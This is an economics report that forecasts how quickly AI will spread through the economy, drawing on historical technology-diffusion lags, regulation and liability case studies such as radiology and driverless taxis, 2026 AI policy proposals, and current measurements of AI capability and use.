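Records of first use are incomplete, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use grows fast at first and then levels off, so a curve that is still steep implies a late start. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the curves for merchant shipping imply that the United States started in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. A 2008 version of the paper gives an average delay of 47 years between invention and first use, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide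 to any single technology.

Countries took up a technology 4.3 years faster for every ten years later that it appeared, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

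However, some recent technologies had long lags, including solar power at 56 years and electric cars at 37. This is partly because Fink and colleagues count from a 1954 solar cell and a 1973 prototype car, long before either product was competitive. Similarly, a forecaster who counts from the first neural networks will find a much longer lag for AI than one who counts from the release of ChatGPT.

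The 45-year average is a bad forecast for AI in the United States, mainly because it measures the time until a country starts using a technology, and Americans already use AI. It also includes many poor countries, which makes it too long, and leaves out technologies that never caught on, which makes it too short.

A better guide is the time a technology takes to spread from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual users. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites an average of 15 years for 21 innovations and 15 to 30 years for most of another 265. Hybrid corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else, took between 4 and 12 years, while steam locomotives took 54.

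### Electric motors and the layout of factories

In 1990, when computers seemed to be doing little for productivity, the economist Paul David compared them with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

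In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Builders therefore stacked the floors around the engine, according to History News Network. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which barely raised productivity.

The gains from electricity came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, as *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* explains. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, dates the main effect on manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David pointed out that owners had little reason to scrap steam-era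 buildings that still worked, so part of the delay came from waiting for old factories to wear out.

### Tractors, horses and cheap farm labour

American farmers kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and tractors did not spread quickly until after 1940. Economists long thought this was too slow and blamed obstacles such as poor access to credit. One study of the Corn Belt found that for every farmer who had a tractor in 1929, another without one should have bought one.

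Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether they could explain the delay without any such obstacle. In their model, farmers can rent any machine, animal or worker, and choose the most profitable combination each year. Given the actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor use.

Tractors cost about the same in the 1920s and the 1940s, but their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages were flat until 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they remained competitive while labour was cheap. A model of tractor adoption predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and far fewer in every decade if tractor quality had stayed at its 1910 level.

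The result shows that obstacles are not needed to explain the delay, but doesn't prove that there were none. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and the model works only if tractors are a very close substitute for horses. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, adds that early tractors were useful for a much narrower range of farm work than later ones. Cost also matters outside farming. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports that profitability and the cost of adoption, along with differences between industries, explain very well how fast 12 industrial innovations spread.

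The effect on jobs came late and was large. Total hours of farm work hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, then fell by 76 percent over the next 40 years.

### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Almon Strowger invented a machine for connecting telephone calls in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies AT&T because the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to a company that was rich and technically sophisticated and made its own equipment.

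AT&T tried mechanical switching in the early 1900s, but the machines were not good enough and the trials produced no real savings. By 1917 its engineers expected mechanical switching to cut the need for telephone operators by 70 to 80 percent. The company opened its first dial exchange in 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

Connecting calls was linked to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire buildings, teach customers to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

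The size of the exchange explains much of the remaining delay. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in big cities but stayed cheap in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

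When a city switched to automatic dialing, the number of telephone operators there fell by nearly half. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that young women who came of age afterwards were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years later, the women who had been operators before the switch were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Automation can eliminate many of the jobs in a large occupation, and harm the people in it, without much effect on total employment.

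How AI might shorten a delay depends on what causes the delay. A delay like the tractor's ends when the machines become better and cheaper, and AI is improving far faster than tractors did. Such improvements help much less when a firm must first rebuild its premises or change a dozen connected activities together. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so no new competitor could build a dial-only network and take its customers. Most firms that are slow to adopt AI are not protected from new competitors in this way.

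### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Firms adopting a major technology spend heavily on new processes, training and data. Statisticians count most of this spending as a current cost, although it is an investment that will pay off later. Measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call the productivity J-curve.

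Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and instead redesign the firm's processes around AI. Measured output falls by 10 percent, to $9 million a year, and measured productivity also falls by 10 percent. If the redesign is worth as much as the goods the ten would have made, true output is still $10 million a year.

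In the third year everyone returns to production, and the better processes raise output to $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises 28 percent that year, although output is only 15 percent higher than at the start. Even 15 percent overstates the gain in efficiency, because part of the increase is a return on the $2 million invested in the redesign. If that investment has to earn 20 percent a year to cover interest and wear, the return is $0.4 million, which leaves an efficiency gain of 11 percent.

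The dip would be smaller for a whole economy. If the share of workers doing this redesign rises from zero to 2 percent over four years, measured growth is about half a percentage point lower in each of those years. Once the share stops rising, it no longer lowers growth, but output stays below its potential until the redesign produces gains.

Weak productivity figures could therefore mean either that firms are investing in reorganisation or that AI is doing little for them. The J-curve is a useful explanation only if its supporters also say how much firms are investing and roughly when productivity should pick up, because without those details it could explain any number of weak years.

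### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but gradually. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Faster progress in methods doesn't automatically speed up the other two.

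They give several reasons to expect adjustment to take decades. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how useful AI is in real work. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations give AI a larger role only as evidence builds that it is reliable. People and institutions also take time to change their habits and structures, as factory owners did when they adopted electricity.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Better models alone would therefore not refute their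 position. Many established organisations rebuilding their work around AI within a few years would be stronger evidence against it.

AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is a shaky estimate, because the median date for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey.

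The AT&T case supports the normal-technology view best, since a capable company took decades to automate one apparently simple task. Tractors support it less well. If farmers bought tractors roughly when doing so became profitable, the history of tractors is weak evidence of how slowly firms would adopt something that is already cheap and good.

### The case that AI will spread faster

Earlier technologies often needed new physical networks. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after it reached cities, and personal computers took about 20 years to reach most American homes. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking. AI reached a level of use in two years that the internet took about five years to reach. But these comparisons count users,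 including workers who consult a chatbot while their jobs stay otherwise the same, much as some factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors without changing the rest of the factory.

AI is also getting cheaper much faster than tractors did. Manuelli and Seshadri's estimates imply that the price of a tractor, adjusted for quality, fell by about a third between 1920 and 1955. If AI algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Korinek estimates, the computing needed for a given task falls by a third in less than six months. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Appel and colleagues find that a model's capabilities influence business use more than its price does.

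Rapid improvement can also delay adoption. In the tractor model, expected progress raises the cost of using a tractor today, because its resale value will fall when better ones appear. Firms that pay for AI by the month avoid that loss on the software, but they can still lose what they spend building procedures around a model that will soon be out of date. Some may therefore wait.

The most novel argument is that AI can do much of the work needed to adopt it. Appel and colleagues credit Korinek with observing that AI may take over from the skilled workers who used to figure out how to use new technologies. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but AI agents can already write the software that connects a firm's systems, clean up its data and draft its new procedures.

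How much time agents save depends on how much work people still have to do. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to reorganise, with 16 months for software and data and 8 for decisions, training and trials. If agents make the software and data work ten times faster, the total falls to 1.6 + 8 = 9.6 months. If the software and data work instead takes 8 of the 24 months, the same speedup only reduces the total to 0.8 + 16 = 16.8 months.

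Appel and colleagues suggest that missing context could hold some firms back. A model can't do complex work well without information that may be scattered across old databases and employees' heads, and gathering it can require expensive changes. New firms can avoid part of this problem by organising around AI from the start. Adoption across the economy may then depend on how fast new firms take business from older ones, and this could happen more quickly than older firms can be persuaded to change.

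### From cases to a distribution of lags

The simplest way to estimate probabilities from history is to treat each past technology as equally likely to resemble AI. The results below use the average lags from Fink and colleagues.

| Comparison group | Median lag | Lag of 10 years or less | Lag of 15 years or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 technologies | 38 years | 13% | 29% |
| The 13 dating from 1950 or later | 14 years | 31% | 69% |
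| Computers, mobile phones and networks, internet (6) | 7.5 years | 67% | 100% |
| Solar, wind and electric cars (3) | 37 years | 0% | 0% |

The estimated lag depends largely on which group is chosen, even when it comes from a fitted trend. For rich countries, the trend across the full set implies a lag of about ten years for a technology invented in 2022. The trend since 1990 implies about one year, but it rests on only 12 estimates for three generations of mobile network. Those estimates also measure how many people live within reach of a signal, which is much easier to achieve than a change in how they work.

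Since AI has already arrived in rich countries, how long it takes to spread is more relevant than how long it took to arrive. Adoption often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the odds of use (the share using the technology divided by the share not using it) grow by the same factor every year. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption multiplies the odds by 81.

Suppose AI does 2 percent of all work, by wage bill, at the end of 2026 and will eventually do all of it. To reach a quarter of the work by the end of 2036, one of the conditions for rapid automation, its odds have to rise from 1/49 to 1/3, or about 16-fold. This happens in time if going from 10 to 90 percent takes no more than

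10 × ln(81) / ln(16.3) = 15.7 years,

which is close to the average for the 21 innovations.

A forecaster might then give a 30 percent chance that AI spreads as fast as hybrid corn (4 to 12 years), a 50 percent chance that it spreads like most innovations (15 to 30 years) and a 20 percent chance that it spreads as slowly as steam locomotives (40 to 60 years). If every value within a range is equally likely, the fast range contributes 30 percentage points and the middle range about 2, so the chance that AI reaches a quarter of the work in time is about 32 percent. If the forecaster instead gives the fast range 10 percent and the slow range 40 percent, the chance falls to about 12 percent.

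The other assumptions matter about as much. With the original weights, starting from 5 percent of work instead of 2 raises the chance from 32 to 59 percent. If AI can never do more than 30 percent of the work, the chance falls to 24 percent. The logistic curve is also an approximation. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow it when the data include how intensively each adopter uses them. Even if AI did a quarter of the work, that would not guarantee faster growth, as the history of electric motors shows.

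These weights apply to a single unknown speed of adoption for the whole economy, but different kinds of work may well adopt AI at different speeds. Customer support may adopt it at a pace like that of hybrid corn, and hospitals at a pace like that of the telephone exchange. Suppose 30 percent of work adopts AI at the fast group's pace, 50 percent at the middle pace and 20 percent at the slow one. AI would then do about 32 percent of all work by 2036, enough to pass the threshold. This figure matches the earlier 32 percent only by coincidence, because the earlier figure was the probability of passing the threshold.

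If adoption speeds differ mainly between kinds of work, the differences partly average out, and the forecast for the whole economy is likely to have a single peak. Two peaks are more plausible if one common factor speeds up or slows down adoption everywhere. The best candidate is how well agents can handle reorganisation.

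## Regulation, licensing and liability as causes of delay

Law could also slow AI's spread across many industries at once. A firm may be unable to use a cheap, reliable system because a statute reserves the work for a licensed person or because nobody will insure against the system's mistakes. To quantify this effect, a forecaster needs to know how much work the rules cover, how long they delay adoption, and how much of that delay would have happened without them.

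### How rules hold back a system that works

Some products need official approval before anyone can sell them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for stated uses, so a developer has to produce evidence for each use it wants to market, and the main burden is the time this takes.

Licensing can delay automation for much longer, because it reserves work for people however good the software becomes. Most licensing laws are older than modern AI, but some new ones target it directly. For example, Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, according to AJMC (2026), a health-care journal.

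Liability can stop a firm from using AI even where the law allows it. Suppose a hospital saves $20 a scan by letting AI read scans alone, and one scan in 20,000 leads to a successful claim of $500,000. If the hospital must now pay claims that the radiologist's insurer used to cover, its expected liability cost is $25 a scan, so it loses $5 a scan even if the AI makes no more mistakes than the radiologist did.

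Payment rules can speed up or delay adoption. The FDA approved software for spotting tumours on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, later paid extra when doctors used it. By 2008 doctors were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, although large studies found that it did not improve diagnosis. A useful tool with no billing code may spread far more slowly.

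Data protection law makes it harder to give AI the records it needs, especially in health and finance. Unions can also negotiate limits on automation. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. Limits on data centres and power make computing scarcer for every user. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in early 2022.

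### Radiology

CheXNet, an AI model released in 2017, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa points out in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the model is free and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Yet demand for radiologists is at a record high.

Slow approval explains little of the continued demand for radiologists. More than three-quarters of the medical AI software that the FDA has cleared is for radiology, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). The law firm Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists services* describes widespread shortages of radiologists despite hundreds of approved imaging models.

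Rad AI's *If AI Replaces Radiologists, Who Owns The Outcome?* reports that the head of America's largest municipal health system has suggested that only regulation is keeping AI from replacing radiologists. If so, the uses that are already legal should have eased the shortage of radiologists, because a radiologist may use AI to get through more scans in a day as long as they check and sign the reports.

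Limited reliability is one reason this has helped so little. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, most tools look for a single finding on a single type of scan, while a complex scan can require judging dozens of organ systems. Rad AI sells software to radiologists and so benefits if they keep their jobs, but others describe similar limits. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* notes that systems that do well in controlled tests often do worse in hospitals, where patients and scanning procedures vary. In May 2026, Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* reported that the algorithms still needed extensive oversight and validation.

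Demand for scans has also grown. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and doctors order extra ones for fear of being sued. If reading images took a third of a radiologist's time and AI did all of it, each radiologist could handle 50 percent more patients. But if the number of scans grew by 3 percent a year, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before within 14 years.

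Liability matters most for the next step, letting AI read scans alone. According to AJMC, physicians still bear most of the legal responsibility for errors, and software companies usually face little liability. However, Europe has allowed one system to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist since 2022, and hospitals there still compete for radiologists. The law therefore probably explains only a small part of the delay since 2017. Its share will grow if general-purpose models become good enough to read most scans alone.

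### Driverless taxis

The effect of law is easier to isolate with driverless taxis, because the same company operates under different rules in different places. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Arizona opened its roads to driverless tests in 2015 and required little paperwork, but Waymo did not offer the public rides without a human driver in the Phoenix suburbs until October 2020. Waymo spent almost all of the 11 years from 2009 to 2020 making its cars safe enough.

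California required more permits, including one to charge for driverless rides. Waymo asked the state's utilities commission for permission to charge in San Francisco in December 2022, and the commission agreed in August 2023. The requirement delayed paid rides there by about eight months, during which Waymo could carry passengers free of charge.

Two months after that decision, a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The suspension was a legal delay, but it resulted from poor reliability and Cruise's incomplete account of the accident.

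Where the law allows driverless taxis, cost and logistics now limit their growth. Waymo has to buy and equip cars, build depots, and map each new city and test its cars there. Its paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to about 400,000 in February 2026, a pace that would double them roughly every 14 months.

Elsewhere the law is the main obstacle. New York's governor proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City in January 2026 but dropped the plan a month later for lack of support in the legislature. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but scheduled full implementation for the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier. Even for this one technology, legal delays range from months to an indefinite wait, and a single national average would hide most of that variation.

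### What rules could cost Europe

The best-known economy-wide estimate comes from Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), whose IMF study *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* uses Acemoglu's formula. They start from a predicted TFP gain of 1.1 percent over five years across 31 countries, then assume that regulation halves the share of work AI can do in every task, occupation or sector the rules affect.

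Under that assumption, occupational licensing and the EU's AI Act each reduce the gain by about 15 percent, and data privacy law reduces it by 10 percent. Together they cut it by over 30 percent, which would lower AI's contribution from about 0.22 to 0.15 percentage points a year.

Misch and colleagues chose the halving as an illustration, midway between rules that have no effect and rules that stop AI use altogether. If rules cut AI's reach by a tenth instead of a half, the combined loss would be around 7 percent. The estimate also assumes that the rules are fully in force in all 31 countries, though some countries have not implemented or do not apply some of them.

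The calculation is more useful for showing how much of the potential gain the rules could affect. If halving AI's reach in licensed occupations removes 15 percent of the gain, those occupations must account for about 30 percent of it. It is still unknown how strongly the rules discourage the use of AI in those occupations, though German firms in one survey named regulation as the most important barrier to adoption.

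### Can rules prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth, meaning a probability of 10 to 33 percent on their scale. Their estimate is for a world that already has AI able to replace most human labour, and the restrictions would have to last for decades.

They accept that AI is easier to regulate than it looked a decade ago. Training an advanced model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and large amounts of data, which copyright law could make unavailable. A frightening accident could also build public support for strict limits.

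They expect three pressures to weaken such limits over time. AI that can replace workers would be worth more than any other recent invention, governments would fear falling behind military rivals, and training would keep getting cheaper. The image recognition estimates they cite imply that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If a treaty banned training runs above a fixed amount of computing, then at those rates developers could match a model trained at the limit with 13 to 100 times less computing five years later. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more and more developers.

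The main historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled machines and blueprints out from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home.

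Nuclear power is a useful test of whether regulation can delay a valuable technology. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although weak electricity demand and cheap gas also contributed. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear energy, because its economic and military value are both so large. But the United States kept thousands of warheads throughout the 34 years in which it approved no new reactors. A government could similarly race to build military AI while keeping AI out of its courts and hospitals.

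Restrictions on genetically modified crops have also lasted. In the United States, these crops now cover more than 90 percent of the land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton. The European Union allows farmers to grow only one, a maize it approved in 1998, and most member states have opted out of growing it. Competition from American farmers has not changed this, partly because Europe imports modified soya for animal feed. A similar ban on AI would be far more expensive, but Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether delays get shorter as a technology becomes more valuable.

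Rules that only reserve some jobs for people could not easily prevent explosive growth. If the law kept 25 percent of tasks for people and all the others became free, output could still rise eightfold, even with an elasticity of substitution of one-third. That would be growth of 23 percent a year over ten years, or about 7 percent a year over thirty. To prevent very fast growth, rules would have to cover more of the economy or stretch the change over several decades.

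The 10 to 33 percent estimate does not apply directly to rapid automation by 2036. Rules would need to last only ten years, but they would have to keep growth below 6 percent, which is harder than keeping it below 30.

The strength of the rules may also depend on how capable AI is. Governments give up little by restricting AI that is only moderately useful, so those restrictions are more likely to survive than restrictions on extremely valuable AI, which would face much greater pressure to be relaxed. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point about correlated obstacles, and it implies that regulation could widen the gap between small and large economic effects. A serious accident could narrow that gap by leading governments to restrict the most capable systems most tightly.

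### Policy in 2026

Proposals to slow AI down gained ground in late 2026. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Its main speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes as a sign of competitive pressure. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

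In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations lie ahead once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

Even 18 months is short compared with most adoption lags. A longer wait would matter more if AI research became almost fully automated. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each model to improve its successor, they could repeat the cycle at most four to six times a year. The proposal would therefore reduce the odds of the most extreme growth, but it would hardly affect a forecast of gradual change, because firms could keep adopting existing models during the wait.

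AI developers' own decisions can delay deployment even when no law requires it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei still rejects a general pause.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The effect on jobs would depend on what "control" means. If it means being able to shut a system down, it would make little difference to most firms. A requirement that a person approve each decision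 would limit automation much as a licence does.

Other policies would loosen the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and calls for new restrictions are growing.

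Most of these proposals concern the companies that build AI. Licensing boards, medical payment schedules and union contracts have more influence over whether AI may do the work of a nurse or a lawyer, but they get much less attention. Forecasters should be wary of revising their adoption odds much because of a national AI bill.

### Putting friction into a forecast

Forecasters can account for regulation by dividing the economy into parts and giving each its own delay. Suppose 70 percent of work is lightly regulated and 30 percent heavily regulated, and that AI raises productivity in each part by 5 percent a year once firms there begin to use it. Firms in the lightly regulated part begin at the end of 2027, after a delay of one year.

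If L and H are the factors by which AI has multiplied productivity in the lightly and heavily regulated parts, the earlier bottleneck formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, multiplies output by

[0.7 × L^(−0.5) + 0.3 × H^(−0.5)]^(−2)

By the end of 2036, L is 1.05^9 = 1.55. If the heavily regulated part waits six years, it has had four years of progress by then, and H is 1.05^4 = 1.22. Output is then 1.44 times what it would have been without AI. The table compares this result with those for a shorter and a longer wait, based on growth of 2 percent a year without AI.

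| Delay in the heavily regulated part | Output above no-AI path, end of 2036 | Average GDP growth, 2032 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 7.1% |
| 6 years | 44% | 6.8% |
| 10 years or more | 35% | 5.4% |

A six-year delay lowers output by 2036 but barely reduces growth in the last five years, because the regulated part has begun to catch up. Only a delay of about a decade brings growth below the 6 percent needed for rapid automation. A forecaster who gives the three delays probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent would put the chance of growth reaching 6 percent at 70 percent, if AI is as useful as in the example.

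If AI raised productivity by 10 percent a year instead of 5, growth would exceed 8 percent even if the heavily regulated part of the economy did not use it during the decade. The example also assumes that workers can move freely to where they are most needed. Licensing requirements make it hard for a displaced office worker to become a nurse, so the losses from delay could be larger than the table shows.

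## What measurements of the economy show so far

The adoption speeds and delays in the examples so far were assumptions, some of which can be checked against current data. AI capability, adoption and economic outcomes need to be measured separately because capability has been rising much faster than economic outcomes.

### What AI systems can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and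 public models now reach up to 27 hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by ErnestScribbler (2026), estimated doubling times change by less than 10 percent however the analysis treats uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that the same proportional increase in time horizon is not always equally hard. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth looks more impressive than it was.

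A larger problem is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had six models attempt real tasks from its office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

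The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in ordinary work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with data OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. In the extrapolation, the best models on 1 September have an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take people 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

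Those ratios exaggerate the gap. METR's highest figure, 27 hours, is for 50 percent success, and a horizon at 80 percent is always shorter. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible or too vague to satisfy. If these made up more than a fifth of the total, no system could reach 80 percent success at any task length. Even so, a 30-fold gap is large enough that a forecaster who uses benchmark horizons directly to set an economic model's "share of tasks AI can do" will set it much too high.

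### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

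METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

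Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the laboratory attributed an unusually good new model to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

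The two companies may differ in how far they have automated research, or their indices may measure different things. Anthropic's result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

The economic effect depends heavily on whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising. If the pace doubles once, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old rate, three years bring 14 years' worth. Progress has been faster for only about a year, which is too short to show whether the pace will keep rising or has risen just once. That year of faster progress is still the main reason to keep some probability on capabilities arriving much sooner than past trends imply.

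### Why surveys of AI use disagree

In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by Appel and colleagues, 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. In August 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that just under 10 percent of firms used AI.

The Gallup and Census Bureau figures can both be right. Gallup counted anyone who used AI at least a few times a year, and only 8 percent of employees used it daily. The Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, which leaves out a clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot. When the bureau later widened its question to cover any business function, the reported rate rose by more than half. Managers may also not know what AI tools their staff use.

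Firm size also affects measures of AI adoption, because most firms are tiny. If nine firms with 10 workers each don't use AI and one firm with 110 workers does, only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 55 percent of the workers.

Data on work hours are closer to what is required for the economic models. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers and found that they spent 5.7 percent of all work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. They estimated that this saved time equal to 1.6 percent of all work hours. The odds that an hour of work involved AI were growing by almost 60 percent a year, faster than the one-third a year that would raise AI's share of all work from 2 percent in 2026 to a quarter in 2036. However, this comparison overstates AI's progress, because an hour spent using a chatbot is still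 an hour of human work.

Most evidence on whether AI replaces people comes from AI developers. In Appel and colleagues' data, 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface was automated, meaning the model completed a task with little back-and-forth. The share of Claude chatbot conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months. These figures cover one company's customers, and coding dominates their use. Some of the automated tasks may also be ones that nobody was previously paid to do.

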